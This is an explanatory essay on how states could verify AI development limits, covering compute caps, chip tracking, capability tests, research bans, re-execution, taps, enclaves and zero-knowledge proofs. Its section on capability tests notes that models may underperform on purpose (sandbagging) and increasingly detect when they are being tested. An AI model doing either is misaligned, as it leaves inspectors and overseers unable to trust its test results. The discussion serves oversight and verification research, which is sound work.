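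Gargiulo and Kulp put their sensor around the same kind of cable, and they acknowledge that attackers have used such signals to steal models. Taking fewer readings should reduce this risk. Their classifier worked almost as well with one reading in 256, though that was still about 39,000 readings a second. The simulated building meter needed only two a second, far too few to follow individual calculations.

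Even the building's rhythm reveals some information, because it depends on the model's size, the amount of data in each step and how the owner divides the work among the chips. An outsider would struggle to separate these influences but could more easily see when a long training run started and stopped. A rival that also knew the number of chips could then estimate the run's compute. Most developers could accept that, and even a leak of the architecture, since most language models are variants of the same published design. A leak of the weights would be far more serious, so the agreement should limit how often the sensors take readings and how close they get to the chips.

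### Hidden chips and scattered training

None of these measurements helps with chips the verifier doesn't know about. In the example, about 3,200 hidden chips running at full speed could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. That is roughly 0.2% of the H100s that Nvidia was expected to ship in 2024, so a small gap in the records could hide enough chips to break the cap.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends following chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. Few companies can make advanced chips, but an owner could hide a data centre underground or spread its chips over many small sites. If every chip had a number in a register, inspectors could ask to see a random sample. If 0.2% of the chips were missing, a sample of 1,500 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But sampling would not find chips that were never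 registered, and inspectors would have to trace the many chips sold before the register existed.

Training one model across several data centres makes a cap harder to check, even when the verifier knows about every chip. Developers are getting better at this, so inspectors can't clear a site just because it is too small to break the cap on its own. They have to add up all the chips that one owner controls, and for a large state the total is far above what the cap would allow.

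One remedy is to restrict the connections between chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of groups of 128 chips, with fast links inside each group but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry users' questions and the model's answers, but not the volume of data that chips exchange during training. In ninety days, one group could do about 10²⁴ FLOP, or 1% of the 10²⁶ cap, so it would need 25 years to reach the cap. Inspectors could then rely on counting chips again, even for an owner with a million of them, and would not need to see any code. This would stop working if developers found ways to train models over very slow links.

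A cap on training compute also doesn't limit the compute an owner uses to run a model. Reasoning models generally do better when they work on a problem for longer, so an owner could stay under the cap and still get better results. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and running a model may stop being a reliable basis for rules. The distinction may also become harder to see from outside, because reasoning models learn by trial and error, which means the chips are running the model for much of the training. A cap on the number of chips would cover both, but it would also limit ordinary customers' use of AI, and better algorithms would still let the owner do more with the same chips.

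## Which limits would require access to models, code or research?

A cap on training compute limits how much arithmetic goes into a model, but governments care mostly about what the model can do. DeepSeek reported that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took 2.788 million chip-hours. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million chip-hours on better chips and performed no better, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). Some people doubt DeepSeek's figure, but if it is roughly right, a cap strict enough to block Meta's model could have allowed DeepSeek's.

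### A cap that loosens by itself

Researchers measure this kind of progress with effective compute, which is the compute a training run uses multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a reference date. If efficiency improves by a factor of g every year, a run of C FLOP that takes place t years after the reference date has an effective compute of

E = C × gᵗ

Suppose two states cap training runs at 10²⁶ FLOP, and g is 3. Two years later, a run at the cap has an effective compute of 10²⁶ × 3² = 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so it produces a model that would have required nine times the permitted compute when the states signed. To keep the cap as strict as it was, the states would have to divide it by three every year, lowering it to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP after two years.

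A lower cap is harder to check. Under the original cap, a chip count alone could clear the state with 10,000 chips for ninety days, but that state could reach 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in thirteen days. Under the lower cap, a count would be enough only for owners of about 1,400 chips or fewer, and everyone else would have to show how they had used their chips. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes the extreme case, in which a single consumer chip could train a dangerous model and limits on compute would probably stop working altogether.

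Nobody knows g very well. The threefold figure comes from Anson Ho and colleagues, who in 2024 compared 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts the results of many tests on one scale, gives a higher estimate. So does *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, where Barnett and Scher also work. It covers only models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the evidence and offers a best guess. The newest figure, in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), is an average of four earlier estimates, with half the weight on the compute needed to run a model,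 not to train it.

| Estimate | Yearly gain (range) | Effective compute of a 10²⁶ FLOP run after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 3× (1.5–64×) | 9 × 10²⁶ |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× (2–50×) | 3.6 × 10²⁷ |
| MIRI | 16–60× | 2.6 × 10²⁸ to 3.6 × 10²⁹ |
| Epoch AI | 10× (2–50×) | 10²⁸ |
| Tadepalli | 2.5× (1.5–7.5×) | 6 × 10²⁶ |

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as progress. MIRI's number is the rate at which the compute needed to match an existing model falls, and one way to match a model is to train on its answers, which is called distillation. Epoch AI points out that distillation does not help anyone reach a new level of ability with the same compute. If a cap held every developer to the same level, there would be no stronger model to learn from. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also measures how much ability rises at a fixed amount of compute,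 which is closer to what negotiators need to know.

Scale may matter even more, because Gundlach and colleagues argue that the biggest improvements help mainly in larger runs. If so, part of the measured progress came from developers' growing budgets, and a cap would stop that part. Tadepalli calculates from their results that improvements that help equally at every scale raised efficiency only 2.6-fold between 2012 and 2023, or about 9% a year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would achieve after two years what takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP now, and the cap would hardly need lowering. But Gundlach and colleagues experimented on tiny models and left out post-training and most improvements in data, so 9% is probably too low.

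Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared the test scores and training compute of 809 models. They found that progress shared by the whole industry made compute 7.5 times as effective between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3.5 times a year, which is close to the figure from Ho and colleagues. They attribute 80–90% of the performance of the best models to compute, so a cap would restrain the frontier more than anything else. Among smaller models, however, some developers get up to 61 times as much out of their compute as others. A developer with better secret methods could therefore build a much better model than another developer under the same cap.

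A threefold gain from algorithms each year is a reasonable figure to plan with, and even at that rate a fixed cap on compute would slow AI considerably. The compute in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). With the gain from algorithms, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, and a fixed cap would reduce this to threefold. But effective compute would still grow 81-fold in four years. Barnett concludes that governments wanting to hold AI back for more than a few months would probably have to restrict research as well. They could also try to limit what models can do or how developers make them.

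### What tests can and cannot prove

A capability cap would forbid models that can do something dangerous, such as design a pathogen or carry out AI research unaided. To check it, a verifier needs at least the right to question the model and read its answers. It also needs proof that the model it tests is the one in use, because otherwise the developer could present a weaker one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests confirming that the same code and weights run during the test and afterwards, which a chip could in principle do without revealing them. The verifier does not have to see the weights, the architecture or the training recipe.

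The tests are not good enough for this inspection to be as light as it sounds. A model that writes a working computer virus clearly has the ability, but one that fails may lack it, or the inspectors may have asked badly, denied it a tool it needed or stopped it too soon. The model may also have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Verification for International AI Governance* counts this among the open-ended problems of testing models. Scher adds that models are getting better at noticing when someone is testing them.

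Even with an honest model and a good question, inspectors can miss a dangerous ability. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task once in 200 attempts on average. It will fail 300 tests in a row with probability 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 22%. Yet anyone who can run it 1,000 times will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%. More tests would make a miss less likely, but only for the questions the inspectors thought to ask.

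Testers can look for hidden abilities by training the model a little further on the dangerous task and seeing how quickly it improves. This is a better test than asking the model questions, but it requires more access, because someone has to run the tester's training code on the developer's weights. Asking questions also carries a risk, because an inspector allowed unlimited questions could collect enough answers to distil the model. An agreement would therefore have to limit the number of questions.

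Tests can therefore prove that a developer has broken a capability cap, but not that it has kept to one. Negotiators might try to allow for this by setting the cap well below the dangerous level. Barnett doubts they would know where to set it, because benchmarks often miss the abilities that matter and nobody can reliably translate a score into a level of risk. Scher proposes using tests more modestly, as an alarm. If an agreement has frozen compute and research, models should stop improving, so inspectors could use an unexplained jump in scores to decide where to look. They would only need to repeat the same tests over time, not prove that a model lacks some ability.

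The right to test a model is also useless if the verifier doesn't know that the model exists. And by the time a test reveals a forbidden ability, the developer already has the weights. The developer could offer to delete them, but Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Training leaves copies of the weights on many chips, and developers save earlier versions as they train. Since a finished model needs so few chips to run, the verifier would then have to watch far smaller clusters. For this reason Barnett would rather stop such models before anyone trains them, which a capability cap alone cannot do.

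### Rules about the recipe

An agreement could instead control what goes into a model. Scher gives the example of limiting computer code to 5% of the training data and also capping scores on tests of AI research, to keep developers from building models that can automate that research. The verifier needs to learn only the share of code from the data, and can do so without seeing the whole collection. A random sample of 2,000 passages would measure a 5% share to within about one percentage point.

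The hard part is ensuring that the sample comes from the data that trained the model, because a developer could show inspectors a harmless collection and train on another. Scher points to early methods for proving that a given set of data produced a given model, but they need more research before a treaty could rely on them.

Other rules about data would be harder to apply even to an honest sample. Inspectors could use detection software to enforce a limit on AI-written text, but they have no such test for a ban on "better" data, which Scher concedes an agreement may struggle to define. If inspectors had to judge quality by reading the data, they would learn part of the developer's recipe, including which worked examples and exercises it thought worth paying for.

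Required safety steps raise similar problems. Suppose developers must train every model to refuse requests for help with biological weapons. The verifier needs evidence that the training took place and that it produced the finished weights, since a developer could comply and then undo the effect with a little more training. To get that evidence, the verifier has to follow the run from beginning to end, including the code and the order of the steps. This would still show only that the developer took the step, and checking whether it worked would require the same imperfect tests.

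The most demanding rule of this kind would require other governments to approve a safety case, a structured argument that a particular model is safe. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that this would be closer to an ideal agreement than a compute threshold would be. But reviewers can't assess the argument without seeing its evidence, which could include almost anything the developer of a frontier model knows about it.

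### A ban on research

Restricting research would deal with better algorithms directly. Scher starts from a draft treaty that combines chip controls with a ban on some AI research, and asks how governments could verify compliance with the ban. Scher leaves its exact scope open. The main target is research that makes frontier models more capable, but the ban might also cover research on better AI chips and on methods of training one model across many small sites, which would make the chip controls easier to evade. Scher considers three kinds of violator: a secret government project, an established company such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, and a rogue academic with strong convictions and little money.

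The paper lists 28 mechanisms in four groups:

- Eight are for finding or deterring secret projects. They include whistleblowers, spying, interviews with researchers, international search warrants and, less promisingly, lie detectors.
- Twelve apply to organisations that have to declare themselves because their permitted work is close to the forbidden kind. An AI system could review their code, auditors could work on the premises, and employees from different divisions could sign statements that no banned research was under way.
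- Five apply to chips the verifier already monitors, and include checks on training runs, training data and the tasks people give to AI models.
- Three aim to keep research-capable models and unpublished methods from being developed or spreading, which is prevention more than verification.

In principle, the verifier needs to know only whether any code, experiments or staff time went into banned research, but finding out requires a person or machine to examine all the permitted work too. Inspectors who measured railway wagons outside a missile plant could ignore nearly everything that happened inside, but research inspectors have no comparable object to measure.

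For detecting secret projects, Scher has the most confidence in whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work. Both can start immediately, and a whistleblower can report a forbidden project without revealing anything about the permitted ones. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests also offering informants and their families asylum. For declared organisations, Scher prefers automated methods such as code review, in which an AI system reads all the code but reports only suspected violations. The developer would have to prove that all its code had gone through the review, and both sides would have to trust that nobody could fool the reviewer.

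Scher also guesses that making the research a crime would reduce it to 1–10% of its previous level, since companies and investors mostly obey the law. This estimate is of little use for predicting what a government that has decided to cheat would do.

### Eight chips in a back room

Inspectors may be unable to find illegal research by looking for chips, as they would with an illegal training run, because some innovations take few chips to develop. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 innovations that went into pre-training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated from the original papers how much computing each had taken to develop. Developing the Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on a single machine with eight chips.

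About half of the innovations would have been possible with no more than eight H100s. A limit on total compute at the level of GPT-2, a 2019 model, would also have allowed about half of them. Scher puts that limit at around 10²¹ FLOP, which eight H100s running at full speed could perform in a day and a half. That limit is a hundred-thousandth of the 10²⁶ FLOP that a cap on training runs might allow.

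A machine with eight chips can sit in an ordinary office, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters. Inspectors enforcing a research ban therefore could not depend on satellites, power meters or chip registers. They would have to look at code and talk to people, which would bring them much closer to secret algorithms.

Barnett's count probably understates how much compute research takes. It leaves out failed experiments, most of the later work of confirming that an idea holds up at scale, and everything that closed laboratories keep secret. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the amount also grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take about 10²⁴ FLOP and the equivalent of 1,000 H100s. A cluster of that size is easier to notice, but Barnett expects that researchers with a reason to hide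 would turn to ideas that need less compute.

Some ideas show their value only in large models. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of multi-query attention, a way of saving memory. Researchers introduced it in 2019 and tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a major concern, so its benefits were not obvious until models grew. A secret team with eight chips might come up with an idea like this, but it would need a big cluster to find out how much the idea helps or to benefit from it.

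This is a good argument for Scher's proposal to review large training runs for new methods. Every developer would submit the code for its runs on monitored chips, perhaps only for those above a certain size. An automated reviewer would check that the methods were either known before the ban or irrelevant to frontier AI. Inspectors would not have to find eight chips in a back room, because a discovery made there would show up in the review when someone tried to use it at scale. The check would not work against a state with a large secret data centre.

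Enforcing a ban on new methods would also require developers to disclose their existing secrets. To decide whether a method is new, the reviewer would need a record of what each developer was already doing when the ban began, including methods it had never published.

All these checks get harder if AI systems take over the research. A secret project would then need only chips and a capable model, and would not have to recruit scarce experts who might talk. In that case, Scher would use classifiers to screen the requests that people and programs send to AI models on every monitored chip. But a model needs few chips to run, so the secret project's chips might not be monitored.

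### Pacing automated research

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Thinking Machines, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They believe AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

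The statement does not say what to limit, so no one can say exactly what inspectors would have to see. IFP, an American think tank, calls the term "pacing" vague and proposes a more definite version. Experts would specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for them. If a company exceeded the threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing to safety research or to new uses for existing AI.

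If states wrote such a threshold into an agreement, it would be one of the harder limits to check. The same model on the same chips may be writing software for a customer or designing its own successor, and only the content of the work differs. A verifier would need to know at least how much of a company's computing goes into research by AI systems. To work that out, a person or a machine would have to read the instructions those systems receive, which amount to the company's research plans. IFP recommends preparing first by forming an industry consortium to develop verification technology and building a data centre designed to be fully verifiable.

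The draft treaty that Scher and Barnett use combines a compute cap with a research ban, so verifying it would require the least revealing checks in the table below as well as some of the most revealing ones.

| Kind of cap | Least information the verifier needs | What people would learn by looking directly |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | How many chips there are, of what type and where | Size and location of data centres |
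| Training compute | The number of chips if the owner has few; otherwise, how much compute each large run used and that nothing else ran | Model size, amount of data and possibly the training code |
| Capability | Test results, and proof that the tested model is the one in use | What the model can do, and its weights if testers get a copy to train further |
| Training data or safety steps | Whether the developer followed each rule, and proof that the recorded training produced the model | Data mix, training code and order of steps |
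| Research | Whether any code, experiment or staff time went into banned work | Algorithmic insights, failed experiments and research plans |
| Pace of automated research | How much computing goes into research by AI systems | Instructions to those systems, and the research plans in them |

For the limits below the first row, a human inspector would see much more than the verifier needs to know. *Verification for International AI Governance* estimates that states could not verify rules about data-centre computations today, but could after five years of serious effort, mostly by having machines carry out the inspections.

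## Can compliance be checked without anyone seeing the secrets?

Two parties that distrust each other must both trust a machine that inspects secret files. The verifier needs to know that the machine examined the real files, and the inspected party needs to know that it revealed only a verdict. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out a protocol for checking AI training this way. Later designs have kept its central idea that the developer commits to its records in advance and the verifier then tests a random few of them.

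### One training run, from start to verdict

Suppose a developer declares the training run from the earlier example, with 500 billion weights, 20 trillion tokens and about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, under a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP. The verifier wants to confirm this, but the developer doesn't want to reveal the data, the code or the weights.

The protocol depends on commitments. A commitment is a short fingerprint that a public formula computes from a file. If anyone changes a single character of the file, the fingerprint comes out completely different, and nobody can work backwards from the fingerprint to the file. A developer who hands over a file's fingerprint has therefore fixed its content without revealing it. With one safeguard that Shavit suggests, the early commitment in step 1, the protocol runs roughly as follows:

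1. Before training starts, the developer commits to the code, the settings and the data, in the order the model will read them.
2. During training, the developer regularly saves a snapshot of the weights and commits to it. The work between two snapshots is a segment.
3. At random moments, software built into each chip records a fingerprint of the weights in the chip's memory. Inspectors later collect these records from a random sample of chips, and the developer has to match each one to a declared run.
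4. After training, the verifier picks segments at random.
5. The developer loads the files for those segments into a trusted cluster, a small set of computers that both sides have vetted and cut off from the outside world. The cluster checks that the files match the commitments.
6. The cluster trains the model again from the snapshot at the start of each segment and compares the result with the snapshot at the end. This is called re-execution.
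7. The cluster checks the files against the rules, for example by adding up the compute, and reports only whether the run passed.

The records from the chips tie the developer's files to the hardware, and collecting them would take a sizable but feasible number of inspectors. Shavit estimated that in a world with ten million fast AI chips, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching any forbidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP within a month. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about a tenth as many inspectors. They wouldn't have to enter the data centre, because the owner could remove the storage drives and send the chosen chips to a neutral site.

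### Three hundred checks

The arithmetic is the same as for missiles inspected at random. If 1% of the segments are false, 300 random checks find at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. That holds whether the run has ten thousand segments or ten million.

Smaller violations take more checks to detect. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a draft design from MIRI, calculates that if only 0.1% of the records are false, 300 checks will find a false one about 26% of the time. The verifier would need 3,000 checks to get back to a 95% chance.

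A run that breaks a compute cap would be difficult to fit into such a small share. The owner of 100,000 chips can do at most 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in ninety days, so a forbidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take up about 13% of that capacity. If all ninety days of work were divided into equal segments, 22 random checks would give a 95% chance of hitting the forbidden run. With a million chips, it would take about 233 checks. A rule about training data is harder to enforce by sampling, because a small amount of banned material might appear in only a few segments.

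The checks require a manageable amount of extra compute and storage. Suppose the developer divides the declared run into 10,000 segments. Repeating 300 of them takes 3% of the original compute, or about three weeks on a trusted cluster of 1,000 chips running at full speed. The developer also has to store 10,000 snapshots of at least a terabyte each. With 30,000 shorter segments, repeating 300 would take only 1% of the compute and a week on the cluster, but the snapshots would need three times as much storage.

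All these figures depend on the unproven assumption that repeating a false segment always exposes it. Shavit borrowed the method from "proof of learning", which other researchers invented to settle disputes over who trained a model. Attackers have since fooled the original version. In 2025, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* still listed tests for deceptive code and data among the unsolved problems.

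Shavit replies that developers must commit to their records before they know which tests the verifier will use, so the verifier can keep some tests secret, as the IAEA does. But a developer will probably want to read any program before it runs on the weights. In Cankaya's more practical version of the idea, the records stay in storage, so the verifier can come back years later with better software, and a developer who cheated would have had to predict what that software could find.

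### Close enough

Even an honest developer's segment may not repeat exactly, because computers round their results and the order of the arithmetic affects the rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first and then adds 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Thousands of chips training a model together don't always add their results in the same order, so the results of two otherwise identical runs gradually diverge.

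The trusted cluster therefore allows for a tolerance. It accepts a segment if

‖W − W′‖ < ε

where W is the developer's snapshot at the end of the segment, W′ is the cluster's own result, and the bars stand for the overall distance between the two lists of weights. Because each check starts from one of the developer's snapshots, the drift builds up over one segment at most. The tolerance ε still has to be large enough for honest runs to pass and too small for a dishonest one, and the right value depends on the chips and on the length of the segment.

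Cankaya would rather remove the drift. If the developer records the type of chip, the exact weights, how the work was divided among the chips, the software versions and how many requests the chips handled together at each moment, another computer can reproduce the same rounding. Cankaya has shown this for running an open-weight model with 4 billion weights, but not for training it, and hasn't yet made the replay software fast.

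Exact replay would also help verify trial-and-error learning. Shavit observed in 2023 that a developer can't commit to the data for this kind of learning in advance, because the model produces the data during training. The problem has grown since then because today's reasoning models learn largely in this way. A developer could still commit to each batch of the model's attempts as it appears, but the verifier would then have to check that the declared model produced them.

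Hardware faults and software bugs will cause some false alarms. If one honest segment in a thousand fails its check, checking 300 honest segments will produce at least one failure about 26% of the time. Cankaya compares these false alarms to the faulty intelligence on Iraq's weapons, and wants the two sides to agree in advance on how to investigate a mismatch before anyone calls it a violation. Each stage of the investigation would disclose a little more.

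### Accounting for the rest of the time

Re-execution can show that the declared run was genuine, but the chips may also have done undeclared work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore requires the declared work to add up to all the work the hardware could have done.

If the owner of 100,000 chips in the earlier example runs them at 40% of their peak speed on real work, they can do about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in ninety days. If the owner declares 0.6 × 10²⁶ for the training run and 2.4 × 10²⁶ for serving customers, the unexplained remainder is about a tenth of the cap. If the owner declares the same training run but only 1.0 × 10²⁶ for customers, 1.5 × 10²⁶ is unexplained, which is enough for a forbidden run. The owner would then have to show that the chips had been idle, perhaps using the power meters.

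The result depends heavily on the 40% efficiency figure. If the chips could reach 55%, they could do a further 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is more than the cap. The verifier therefore needs to know the best efficiency anyone could achieve with that work on those chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also lists this as an open research problem. Re-execution gives the verifier a starting point, since the trusted cluster can time the segments it repeats.

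Cankaya also suggests a memory check, in which the verifier fills a machine's spare memory with random data and then asks for pieces of it at short notice. If the answers come back fast enough, the machine was still holding the random data, so it had no room for another model. Filling the fast memory of a group of servers takes tens of minutes and filling their drives takes hours, so the verifier could do this only occasionally.

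### Whose computers?

The protocol assumes that both sides can trust the same cluster, including its chips. But Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the world's AI chips, and a Chinese developer might reasonably worry about loading its best model into them for an American inspector. An American inspector would have similar doubts about a report from a Chinese chip that everything was in order. Nuclear inspectors had the same problem with the electronic boxes meant to check warheads, and a modern AI chip is far more complicated than those boxes.

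Shavit proposes publishing the designs of the chips' security parts, so that both sides can look for flaws, and tracking the chips from the factory onwards. Cankaya thinks researchers should give up on building complex chips that both sides trust, because there is no accepted way to show that an electronic system contains no hidden weakness. Researchers in nuclear arms control have tried to do this for thirty years and succeeded only with very simple devices.

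Cankaya's design lets each side rely on a computer it trusts. A sealed room inside the data centre holds at least three small clusters, one trusted by the inspected party, one by the verifier and one by a third party, all from different suppliers. Each cluster gets the same files and does the same check. If the clusters reach the same verdict, it leaves the room, and both sides see exactly what went out. If they disagree, nothing leaves and an investigation begins. Confidential files never leave the building, even in encrypted form.

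The only parts that both sides have to trust are simple enough to inspect. For example, an optical splitter copies the light in one glass fibre into two. The most basic kind is two strands of glass fused together, which each side can examine under a microscope.

A computer simple enough for its owner to trust completely would be too slow to train anything. Cankaya therefore gives each side a small, secure device that sends the heavy work to ordinary AI chips. The device withholds the developer's declared answer from those chips and compares it with their result itself, so a compromised chip can't produce a matching answer without doing the work.

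Using three clusters triples the amount of re-execution, which in the example with 30,000 segments would raise it from 1% of the run's compute to 3%. Cankaya's target is for the whole system to cost less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. The scheme also fails if all three clusters share a flaw, so their hardware and software should have as little in common as possible.

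### Listening on the cables

Shavit's protocol needs chips with built-in software that neither side can alter. By 2023 chipmakers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features this requires. A network tap instead records what goes in and out of the servers, so it works with chips of any age.

A tap copies the traffic on a cable. In Cankaya's design, it immediately turns the copy into commitments. The verifier receives only these commitments, while the inspected party keeps the traffic. When the verifier later asks about a random item, the inspected party takes the matching traffic into the sealed room, where clusters repeat the computation to check whether the declared model would have produced that traffic. Millions of requests may pass through the tap in a day, but the clusters need to repeat only a few hundred or a few thousand.

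Taps are an established technology. Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange, uses 60 devices to copy and time-stamp trading data, partly because financial regulations require it. About a hundred American telecommunications firms have taps for court-ordered surveillance. But those taps serve the network's owner or the police, while an AI tap would have to serve two states that don't trust each other.

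*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a design for such a tap, called the Secure Gateway Device. Processors from each side calculate the fingerprints separately and compare them. The device also removes hidden signals from the traffic. Even if one side's suppliers had tampered with a processor, the other side would see everything the device sent out and could recalculate it. The paper covers only whether the owner has declared all the work truthfully, not which work an agreement should allow.

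Taps are easier to use when a model is answering questions than when it is being trained. A few hundred chips can serve a large model, and the text going in and out fits through one tapped connection. In training, tens of thousands of chips constantly exchange huge amounts of data, so the verifier must either put the whole cluster behind the tap or tap the much faster cables inside it. Cankaya thinks random sampling might make tapping the inner cables practical, but engineers are still testing whether ordinary optical splitters work at those speeds.

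### Chips that vouch for their work

In confidential computing, the chip itself keeps the data encrypted while a program runs, takes a fingerprint of the program, and signs the result with a key that the chip's owner can't read. The verifier can then confirm that an approved program produced the result, without either side seeing the other's files.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a small pilot of this method. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, worked with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. The institute supplied biology questions that it didn't want to reveal, and Anthropic supplied an open-source model as a stand-in for its own. The pilot combined the two inside the protected part of an Nvidia H100 chip. Because the model was open-source, only the questions were secret.

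OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a later pilot on a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The auditing institute AVERI and then Singapore's AI safety institute tested it with unpublished questions. The testers couldn't see the weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the questions or the answers. *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, announces a joint research project between OpenMined and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation on testing models that have to stay confidential.

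Both pilots tested finished models, which is useful for checking a capability cap. Applying the method to a training run would require thousands of protected chips working together, all running approved software. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* puts this kind of proof about a chip's workload in its "requires R&D" category, along with proof of training.

Confidential computing is faster than cryptographic proofs, but everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer, which is hard when the manufacturer comes from the rival state. Hardware security experts also generally accept that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can get past its protections. Shavit replies that most physical attacks damage the chip, so inspectors should be able to find signs of tampering by examining a random sample afterwards. Cankaya proposes guarding the machines around the clock and not letting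 the agreement depend on this technology alone. Confidential computing may already be good enough for a company that wants to reassure its own regulator, but between rival states it is better as an extra layer of protection.

### Replacing the inspector with a proof

A zero-knowledge proof would make the trusted cluster unnecessary. The developer's own computers would produce a file proving that the committed weights gave the declared result, without revealing anything else. The verifier would have to trust only the mathematics and its own software, not anyone's chips.

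To make such a proof, the developer turns the computation into equations between whole numbers and commits to the weights and all the intermediate values. Most of a language model's work is multiplying tables of numbers, which means adding up long lists of products. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe the usual way to check such a sum. In each round, the verifier sends a random number and the developer answers with a short formula, which halves the number of terms left to check. A sum of about a billion terms takes 30 rounds, and a developer who started from a false total would almost certainly fail one of them. For steps that aren't simple sums, the proof shows that each pair of input and output appears in an agreed table.

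The difficulty is that the proof takes a lot of computation. It has to account for every intermediate value, and it uses a kind of arithmetic that AI chips weren't designed for. The measurements below are among the newest, except those for zkLLM and Kaizen, which date from 2024. They come from different chips and cover different tasks, so they are only roughly comparable. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes one of the systems and summarises FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026. The FlashProve overhead figure is from *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). Xia and colleagues report the fine-tuning figure, and *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports the figures in the last two rows.

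| System | What it proves | Model size (weights) | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | One pass through 2,048 tokens | 13 billion | 803 seconds on one chip |
| Sable | A whole reply, but without hiding the weights | 32 billion | 41–50 times as long as running the model |
| FlashProve | By default, the next token after a 1,024-token passage | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | 70–95 times the cost of running the model |
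| VeriLoRA | One step of light fine-tuning | 3–13 billion | 2–4 minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step |
| Kaizen | One step of full training | 10 million | 882 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | A finished model's score on 512 tokens | 13 billion | 131 seconds, added up from tests of the parts |

Proofs about running a model are getting close to practical use. Solberg calculates that Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per weight and token. Sampling further reduces the computing needed. If the verifier asks for a proof of one randomly chosen reply in 10,000, even proofs that take 95 times as much computing as the replies themselves add less than 1% to the owner's total computing. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) also samples inside the model, proving only some of its layers, and reports a single run on a model with 70 billion weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language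 models* (2026) says that proofs like FlashProve's could help verify compliance with "AI pacing requirements".

However, these proofs apply to a whole-number version of the model, so the owner would have to serve customers with that version for the proofs to cover what they receive. Sable's version of a 32-billion-weight model picked the same next token as the original about 86% of the time. Versions of two newer models scored within two percentage points of the originals on standard tests, so the loss of quality is small. Most of these systems also require the architecture to be public, which would matter most to a developer with a secret successor to the Transformer.

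Training is a much bigger problem. If a proof takes 1,000 times as much compute as the work it covers, proving all of the declared run would take 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or 600 times the cap. If the run has a million steps and the verifier picks 300 of them, those steps are 0.03% of the work, and proving them would take 30% as much compute as the whole run. That is a lot, though not absurd. But the factor of 1,000 may be too low, because it comes from light fine-tuning, which changes only a small add-on to the model. Full training changes every weight at every step, and the developer would have to commit to all the weights each time. The largest full-training proof in the table was for a model 50,000 times smaller than the one in the example.

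Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by proving something about the finished model instead of how it was made. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses the test questions, and the developer proves what the model scored. Because the developer commits first, it can't adjust the model to suit the test. This could help enforce a capability cap, although it wouldn't improve the tests themselves. It can't enforce a compute cap, because a test score doesn't show how much compute went into the model.

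### An AI that reads everything and says little

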